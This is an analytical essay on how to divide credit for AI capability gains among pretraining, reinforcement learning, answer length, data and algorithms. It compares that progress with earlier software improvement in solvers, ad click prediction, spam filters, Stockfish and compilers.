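Suppose a model scores 20 on a test. It would score 40 with better pretraining alone, 50 with reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and 85 with both, a total gain of 65 points.

If the better pretraining comes first, it adds 20 points and RL adds the other 45. If RL comes first, it adds 30 points and pretraining adds 35. RL therefore accounts for 69% of the improvement in the first case and 46% in the second. The two changes made separately add only 50 points in total, and the other 15 appear only when the model has both. Something like this happens in practice, because RL can reinforce only what a pretrained model sometimes gets right.

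One solution is to average RL's contribution across the orders, which gives it 37.5 points, or 58%. Such averages are called Shapley values. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used them to divide progress in image recognition among computation, data and algorithms, and found that better algorithms had mattered about as much as more computation.

Averaging treats the causes evenly, but it requires a score for every combination of them. Four causes have 16 combinations, and outsiders usually know only the scores with none of the causes and with all of them. The result also depends on how the causes are divided. Counting the problems used in RL and the model's attempts at them as two causes instead of one would change the share of every other cause.

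Many commonly cited percentages are shares of training data or computation, not of the improvement in ability. Synthetic text made up 40% of Phi-4's pretraining tokens, but it could account for much more or much less than 40% of the model's ability. Shares of computation can also mislead. By DeepSeek's count, training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, under 4% of the nearly 2.8 million used to train its base model. That additional training raised the AIME 2024 score by 62 points. It would still be wrong to credit reinforcement learning with the whole gain, because without the base model's training there would have been almost nothing to reinforce.

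### RL's share of the computation

RL and the rest of post-training have taken from a few per cent to more than half of a model's training computation. DeepSeek's post-training, including the later stages that produced R1 itself, took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what the base model took. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba was using about 5% as much computation to post-train its Qwen models as to pretrain them. They estimated that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was under 5% at launch, and thought it was higher for Gemini 3 but still small.

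Other developers have reported using much more computation after pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. Cursor said that post-training Composer 1.5 took more computation than pretraining its base model.

RL can account for a high share of a model's training compute because the developer did a lot of RL or because the base model took little compute to train. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of the group's research, notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. RL's share could therefore have risen a lot even if the amount of RL had stayed the same.

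There is very little evidence for newer models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, found too little public data on post-training computation to work out a trend. The developers of the leading models of late 2026 are not known to have published how much they use since then.

Kourabi and Patel make the bolder claim that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so that post-training and more RL alone drove the company's gains for 18 months. If they are right, this would be unusually clear evidence of how much models can improve without better pretraining.

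OpenAI is not known to have confirmed this, and Kourabi and Patel don't show how they know it. Other outsiders have guessed that o3 started from a later model, GPT-4.1. Even if the claim is right, post-training includes much more than training on a model's own attempts. Kourabi and Patel say that the large amounts of data OpenAI bought were key to its progress, and that it also uses this data in "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training. The newer models also wrote much longer answers. OpenAI also wasn't typical, since the same article credits Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining runs.

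### What arrived with reasoning models

Progress on several tests sped up when reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, appeared in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, to the early data for each of four measures of ability. It then tested how well each curve predicted the next six months.

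Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of the measures: Epoch's general index of capabilities, an index of maths tests, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

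The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of programming tasks in which a model gets five tries to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their RL at this kind of task, which may explain why progress did not speed up. But there was only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected. The other three measures consist mostly of maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

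Epoch AI can't tell how much of the acceleration came from RL. Within the same few months, developers increased the amount of RL, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them use more computation on each answer. Models with one of these changes generally had the others too. The researchers therefore had results for models with none of the changes and with all of them (the 20 and the 85 in the earlier example), but not for models with only one (the 40 and the 50).

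### Toby Ord's division

In October 2025 Toby Ord tried to recover the missing scores from published test results. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point.

Epoch had tested Sonnet 3.7 with various limits on the length of its reasoning. The model's scores rose by nearly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled, so Ord could estimate how it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. He credited the gap between the two models at that length to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer answers, which used up to 30 times as many tokens on one test.

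The first three columns of figures below are Ord's. The last column is the average over the two orders, as in the earlier example, assuming that the older model would have gained nothing from writing longer answers.

| Test | Points from RL at the same length | Points from longer answers | RL's share in Ord's order | RL's share averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 18% | 59% |
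| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 37% | 69% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 4 | 45 | 8% | 54% |

Ord's numbers support his point about cost, since a company pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. The numbers are less suitable for deciding how much RL contributed, because RL taught the model to make use of the extra length. If a model starts repeating itself after one page, letting it write thirty doesn't help. Counting the extra length first and RL last would therefore attribute the whole gain to RL.

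The true figure probably lies between the last two columns, since the older model would have gained something from extra computation, for example by answering each question many times and taking the most common answer. The more it would have gained, the closer RL's share comes to Ord's figure.

An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI divided the gain about equally. They compared the older model to Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off, and attributed the difference to training. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the difference was due to length, as Ho and Berg acknowledged. Ord's method corrects for this, but it relies on one pair of models and three tests, and his straight lines can't continue forever because no score can pass 100%.

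Ord also argued that scaling up RL gives poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord rounded the second slope to half the first and concluded that RL would need 10,000 times as much computation to produce the same 60-point gain. Without rounding, the estimate is about 4,000 times, so it is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts.

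Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises more serious objections. OpenAI's charts contained few points, and the company had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. RL methods have probably also improved since o1. In one study at much smaller scale, a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Epoch AI accepts that RL works largely by making longer answers useful, but points out that RL can also let a model do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of computation per answer.

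Another way to separate the two is to test models without letting them write out any reasoning. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models could answer this reliably had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Models have therefore improved even without writing longer answers, though far more slowly than on METR's tasks, where they can reason and use tools for as long as the task requires.

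In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizon on those tasks had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about a sevenfold increase each year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

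The growth in time horizons reflects all the causes at once, but it does bear on a forecast from early 2026. *METR Time Horizons* put the recent growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable fraction of computing spending. The reasoning was that developers could multiply a small RL budget by ten quite cheaply, but not a large one. Rapid improvement in November doesn't rule out some slowing. If the pace has held, developers may still have had room to expand RL, or another source of progress may have taken over, such as better training problems or AI's help with research.

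### Algorithms or data

Researchers also measure progress by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one. If a model trained with 10 units of computation does as well as an older one trained with 100, the new method is ten times as efficient. By one well-known estimate, from Ho and colleagues, language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Most people took this to mean that researchers had kept inventing better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for those advances by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer that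 nearly all language models now use, gave a total reduction of 21.7 times. When the researchers measured the changes together, the reduction was only 7.9 times.

The missing gains seem to depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. If that trend continued to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage would be 352 times. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more data, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total of about 3,360. The switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

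A company could therefore have adopted the Transformer in 2017, changed nothing for years except the number of chips, and still appeared to make rapid algorithmic progress. The apparent rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain when compared with plain Transformers of the same size, because it is twice as efficient as them at every size.

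This extrapolates from LSTMs with at most about 20 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that it extends the trend across five powers of ten. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain some of the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues did not test data. They measured how well models predict text, and a dataset full of worked maths problems may barely improve that while greatly raising a model's maths exam score.

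Beren Millidge of Zyphra thinks most recent progress comes from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, which he considers practically identical in design and training set-up. Qwen3 performs vastly better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to its larger and more carefully targeted training data, which includes a great deal of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, so it would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts, which common tests don't cover.

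Millidge describes the evidence as "theoretically just vibes", drawn from experience in the field. His definition of data progress also includes the questions, answers and reasoning that AI companies pay experts billions of dollars to write. He therefore attributes less of the progress to new algorithms, but doesn't attribute all the progress from data to AI-generated text. He proposed testing this by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, with the same computation, to see where the gains come from.

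In a later, smaller experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven public training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice. In their largest runs, the improvement in data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computation, and the improvement in recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

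These gains don't multiply either. If they did, the total would be a factor of 44, but replacing the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 versions gave a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Assuming that both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and data, the share due to data depends on which is updated first. If the data is updated first, it accounts for 92% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, because the newer recipe then adds only a factor of 1.25. If the recipe is updated first, data accounts for 52%. Data contributes more than the recipe in either order, and its average share is 72%.

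The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has limited capacity and so gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn almost anything useful. They add that many design changes matter because they prevent very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. The result also depends on the choice of test. The Pile, a collection that includes legal opinions, patents and program code, did worse than the older web pages on these questions, though it would probably do better on a test about patents.

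Patel and Han did not study synthetic text, which is the most important limit of their work for the question of self-generated data. The collections differed mainly in how people had gathered, cleaned and filtered web pages, so a twelvefold gain from better data is compatible with no gain from text that models wrote.

### A 600-fold saving and falling prices

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) reaches similar conclusions using a rougher method. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. He puts other improvements in separate categories, including methods that make long contexts practical, software tuned to particular chips, better data, and changes such as RL that are hard to express as efficiency gains.

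His worked example is nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 took 32 chips a week to train, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat took three hours on eight newer chips and cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

- Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 6.
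- Better learning algorithms contribute a factor of 5.
- Software tuned to the hardware contributes a factor of 2.5.
- Better data contributes a factor of 8.

In Byrnes's breakdown, data accounts for 33% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, hardware for 28%, algorithms for 25% and tuning for 14%. Only the total and the hardware figure are based on measurements. Byrnes chose the other three figures to show that his account could explain the total, and he says he has no experience of training language models. The data is a collection of educational web pages, so its factor of 8 again comes mainly from selecting pages.

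Byrnes also doubts a figure from Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that such improvements were making training about four times as efficient each year. Over seven years that would come to a factor of about 16,000. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its software then keeps them busy only 40% of the time instead of 60%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. Someone could count the repair as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but that gain is already included if all the new chips were counted at full value.

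Epoch AI is more willing to believe in fast progress. Its best guess, including post-training, is that the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. It agrees with Millidge that most of this may come from data, and finds his point about synthetic data and distillation the most persuasive. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation, though that 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, which suggests that these are not the whole explanation.

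Distillation has a clearer role in the falling price of using AI. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability drops by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Byrnes considers a lower estimate for open models, a factor of about 3 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, and attributes most of that drop to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the answers used to train small models, which then reach levels of ability that used to require a large one.

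At least one large price fall came from shorter answers instead. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach the same score. Each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds. Falling prices are therefore evidence that model-written data spreads existing abilities cheaply, but much weaker evidence that it produced those abilities.

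### The range for self-generated data

A model's attempts during RL are data it generated, and Ord's three tests can be used to roughly bound how much they contribute. RL also needs problems whose answers can be scored, which people or their programs mostly supply. If attempts and scored problems are each useless without the other, and longer answers help only after RL, the gain can be divided by averaging each cause's contribution over every order of adding the three. The attempts then get between 35% and 40% of the gain, depending on the test. The scored problems get the same share, and longer answers get the remaining 21% to 31%.

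Other ways of dividing the credit give very different results. If RL keeps only the credit it gets in Ord's order, and attempts and problems split that equally, the attempts get between 4% and 19%. If the attempts come last in the order, they get all the credit, because none of the gain would have happened without them. The attempts could therefore account for anything from a few per cent to all of the improvement in maths that came with reasoning models, with about a third as a reasonable middle figure. That figure is based on two models from 2024 and 2025. It could have risen since then with heavier use of RL, or fallen with more spending on expert-written problems.

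The contribution of self-generated text in pretraining is even less certain. In the largest experiment with synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model's own documents added only 1.3 percentage points. The other large measured gains from data came mostly from selecting better human text or having another model rewrite it. Leading developers may get much more from their earlier models' writing, but they have published nothing that would show it. Outside maths and code, the public evidence is compatible with a contribution close to zero.

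No one can responsibly give a single percentage for how much of AI's overall progress since 2022 came from self-generated data. It is hard to argue for almost none, because R1-Zero's scores depended on training on its own attempts, or for nearly all, because computing power also grew, better-chosen web text brought a twelvefold gain, and billions were spent on human experts.

A developer could narrow the range considerably by training an old and a new base model, each with and without RL, testing all four versions with short and long answers, and publishing the scores. Each test would have eight scores, enough to average the effect of each cause (base model, RL and answer length) over every order in which the three could be added. Companies already have many of the models they would need. Including tests of law or office work, alongside maths and code, would show whether the result extends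 to tasks that are harder to check.

Researchers would need another experiment to separate the effect of the model's own attempts from everything else in RL. They could train one copy of a model with the usual RL and another on human solutions to the same problems, using the same amount of computation. A third copy could receive random rewards, as a control. If the first copy did much better than the others, that would be good evidence that training on the model's own attempts, scored by a checker, is valuable.

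For pretraining, Patel and Han suggest taking a small collection of excellent human text and testing whether it is better to repeat the text or add synthetic versions of it, using the same amount of computation for each. Developers would need to run this test with the model's own writing as well as a stronger model's, and at a much larger scale than the public experiments. They could also disclose how many of their training tokens came from models, which models wrote them, and how much computation went into writing and filtering them. Those figures would measure shares of tokens and computation rather than of progress, but outsiders could use them to see which experiments resemble how companies train their models.

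## How this differs from earlier software improvement

Most software improves without training. Someone finds a fault or has an idea, a programmer changes the code, people and automatic tests check the result, and the developer releases a new version. Over time, this can produce enormous gains.

### Large gains from written instructions

Companies use linear programming to find the cheapest or most profitable plan within a set of limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make from the materials it has. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, measured the progress of CPLEX, a program that solves these problems. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made it about 3,300 times as fast, an average improvement of 66% a year, and better computers added a factor of 1,600. Together they cut a two-month calculation to about a second.

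Bixby also tested CPLEX on harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to buy. He ran twelve versions on 1,892 real problems, using identical computers. Multiplied together, the speed-ups from each version to the next came to more than 29,000-fold. The biggest jump, over tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers added as many ideas as they could from the previous thirty years of published research. Commercial programs had used almost none of these ideas, so a sudden improvement in a product doesn't have to come from a recent discovery.

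Progress can also stall. Bixby saw essentially no improvement in the standard linear programming algorithms after 2004. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) estimates that better algorithms made solving linear programming problems about 9 times faster over those two decades and whole-number problems about 50 times faster, compared with a 20-fold speedup from hardware. These figures understate the progress, because many problems that now take seconds would have taken the old programs an unreasonably long time.

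Few kinds of software have improved as much as CPLEX. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. Nearly half of the families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a new method replaced one whose number of steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

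The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year on problems with a thousand items, 15% with a million and 28% with a billion. The rate rises with problem size because a better method often saves more on larger problems. If a method reduces n steps to log₂ n, it needs 4 steps instead of 16 for 16 items, but only about 20 instead of a million for a million items. Even with a million items, only 30% of the families improved faster than computer hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

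Epoch AI's best guess is that language models become ten times more efficient each year, which would be much faster than CPLEX's progress, but the low end of its range, a factor of two, would be only slightly faster. The comparison is also inexact because CPLEX got faster at finding answers that were already mathematically determined, while language models also gained new abilities.

### Learning from clicks and spam reports

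Software was learning from its users long before ChatGPT. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google predicted whether someone would click on an ad in its search results. The model had billions of coefficients, which are weights attached to features such as a word in the ad or a country. For each prediction, the software added up the coefficients of only the few hundred features that applied and converted the total into a probability.

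The model made billions of predictions a day and learned from the results as they came in. Suppose it gave an advertisement a 2% chance of a click and the user clicked. The prediction was 0.98 too low, so the software raised the coefficients of the features involved in proportion to that error. If the user didn't click, the prediction was only 0.02 too high, and the software lowered them slightly. The software also made smaller changes to coefficients that were already based on a lot of evidence. Adjusting the size of the changes this way reduced one measure of error by 11.2%, and Google considered even a 1% reduction large.

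Each click changed only a few hundred of the billions of coefficients, so it did little damage to what the model had learned from unrelated searches. Frequent updates are riskier for a language model because its abilities depend on shared weights.

The feedback also suited the task, because the model predicted clicks and users soon showed whether each prediction was right. In a talk about the system, Google (2013) pointed out that the company earned money only when a user clicked. A heart reaction to a chatbot's message is a much less direct sign that the answer was helpful.

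People still designed and supervised the system. Engineers managed thousands of input signals for hundreds of models. The software recorded a model's prediction for each search before training the model on the outcome, so every search could be used for both testing and training. McMahan and colleagues also compared results by country and topic, because the average could improve while results for one group got worse.

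Spam filters learned from users too. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to recognise spam before he tried counting words. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, explains how his program compared about 4,000 spam messages with about 4,000 ordinary ones and gave each word a probability. A message containing "madam" had a 99% chance of being spam, and one containing "shortest" had a 4.7% chance. If a and b are the probabilities for two words, the program combined them as

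ab/(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

For "madam" and "shortest", this gives 83%. The program used the 15 most informative words in each message and treated anything above 90% as spam. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. It also found clues he hadn't thought of, such as the code for bright red text.

Graham proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for spam and one for other mail, so that each person's filter would learn from their own choices. His filter needed only a table of word counts for each user, whereas giving each user their own version of a large language model's weights would be expensive.

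*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes a larger system at Gmail that combined hand-written rules, learned rules and a reputation score for each sender. Clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" helped update the reputations, sometimes very quickly, because a spam campaign could change from hour to hour. But many users rarely reported anything. If most recipients ignored a new kind of spam and the software treated unreported messages as legitimate, it would learn to let that spam through. Engineers therefore had to choose the training examples carefully.

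Continual learning was in commercial use years before ChatGPT. It was practical because each system made one narrow kind of judgement, users constantly showed whether the system was right, and a single mistake usually did little harm. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract may not find out for years whether the draft was any good.

### Stockfish before and after 2020

The chess program Stockfish has improved through both hand-written changes and training. It searches possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Until 2020, it calculated the scores with a formula based on chess concepts that experts had written into the code.

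According to the Stockfish blog, version 3 introduced the project's testing system, now called Fishtest. A developer submits a change, and volunteers' computers play games between the current program and the changed one. For Stockfish 15, developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. In a year, volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A 100-point lead gives an average of 0.64.

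In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions, using a design called NNUE from shogi programs. They trained it on engine evaluations of millions of positions, each based on a moderately deep search, so that it could estimate the result of a search without performing one. The project's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game match against the version with the old formula. The new version won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points.

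Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11 in a test quoted in the forum discussion *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*. The first version of the network therefore accounts for perhaps 70% of the gain, though the tests may have used different conditions. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the versions independently on the same kind of processor, which excludes gains from faster hardware. The last three columns below show the change in Elo for different amounts of starting time per player.

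| Versions | Main source of improvement | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 (November 2016 to January 2020) | Hand-written changes | +126 | +104 | +131 |
| 11 to 12 (January to September 2020) | The first neural network | +168 | +105 | +90 |
| 12 to 18 (September 2020 to January 2026) | Better networks and hand-written changes | +227 | +139 | +135 |

Later networks learned partly from another program. For Stockfish 14, developers combined billions of positions scored by Stockfish with billions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a separate engine that also uses a neural network. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Much of the recent training is therefore distillation, in which Stockfish's network is trained on Leela's scores.

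People continued to design the networks and improve the search by hand. For Stockfish 18, they gave the network direct information about which pieces were under threat. New networks must pass the same kinds of matches as hand-written changes, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*.

### Comparing the two kinds of improvement

| | Rewriting instructions | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
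| What people edit | The program's code | The data, scoring rules and training code; software then changes the weights |
| Whether people can read and explain a change | Usually | They can read the training recipe, but rarely the change in the weights |
| Whether a change affects unrelated abilities | Sometimes, through bugs or shared code | Often, because many abilities share the same weights |
| How people find regressions | Tests with definite answers, code review and user reports | Large samples of tasks, trials with users and user reports |
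| Whether the product can help make its next version | Sometimes, as a tool | Yes, by producing training data, scoring attempts or writing code |
| What the computation costs | Little for the edit, though testing can be expensive | From hours on a few chips to months on tens of thousands |

A hand-written change can come with a reason that other programmers can check. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026) records that Carlos Esparza cut some of Stockfish's work of tracking threats because its network had stopped using information about threats involving kings. Nobody could explain a new set of network weights so simply. Taylor and colleagues had already seen this problem in spam filters. They wanted to be able to explain why the software had classified a message as spam, and gave an early type of neural network as an example of a method that didn't allow this.

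The difference in testing is smaller. Stockfish's developers need statistics for hand-written changes too, because one game is weak evidence of which version is stronger. In one test connected with Esparza's change, the new version won 68,379 games and lost 67,747 out of 262,880, a lead of less than one Elo point. Conventional programs can also break in unexpected places, as happened with the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025. But programmers can often limit the damage by keeping parts of a program separate, which is much harder when a model's abilities share weights.

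Testing can take more computation than training. By the time of Stockfish 14, developers could train a good network in a couple of hours, while the tests for Stockfish 16 could use tens of thousands of processor cores. The balance is different for large language models because pretraining them takes so much computation.

Developers still test new versions before releasing them. When Stockfish's developers added the neural network on 6 August 2020, they left it off by default and allowed time for more testing. It became the default in Stockfish 12 on 2 September. Companies release language models in a similar way, and even Cursor's five-hour loop includes tests.

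Playing a game doesn't retrain Stockfish's neural network. Stockfish 18 can adjust its scores using patterns it finds during a search, much as a chatbot adapts within a conversation. Google's click-prediction model, by contrast, kept updating its coefficients while it was in use, although engineers still tested changes to its design.

### Whether compilers already did this

Developers were using software to help build its successors long before language models existed. For example, they often use one version of a compiler to translate the next version's code into processor instructions. Better compilers speed up other software too. The chess engine Stockfish 2.2.2 ran 5–6% faster on Windows because its developers had switched compilers.

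But a compiler soon stops improving itself. Suppose a new compiler makes every program run 5% faster. Its developers can use it to translate its own code, which makes the compiler 5% faster too. If they repeat the process, they get the same program, because the faster copy follows the same rules. To make it faster still, someone has to think of a better rule and add it to the code.

Chip design software is a closer comparison, because faster chips let engineers run more simulations of the next chip. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks why hardware and algorithms have improved at similar rates. He doubts that better algorithms are the hidden cause of hardware progress and finds it more plausible that faster hardware lets researchers try more ideas for algorithms. On this view, people still had to come up with the ideas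 that faster machines helped them try.

Language models can do some of the work of improving AI systems. Claude can suggest a change to training software, write the code and test it, whereas a compiler can't suggest a better compiler. A language model can also pass on some of its abilities by writing training data for the next model.

Stockfish is a better precedent for this than a compiler, because engine searches supplied the scores that trained its first network. The release that introduced that network brought as much progress as two to four years at the earlier pace, depending on the length of the games. After that release, Stockfish's yearly gain rose from 39 to about 42 Elo points in the fastest games and fell from 41 to about 25 in the slowest. Very strong programs draw more often, which can make later improvements look smaller in Elo points, but there is no clear sign that each network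 sped up the next improvement.

The faster research at Anthropic could also be a single jump. However, Stockfish's network can only score chess positions, while a language model can work on the methods used to train its successor. Stockfish's history is therefore only weak evidence about whether AI research will keep accelerating.
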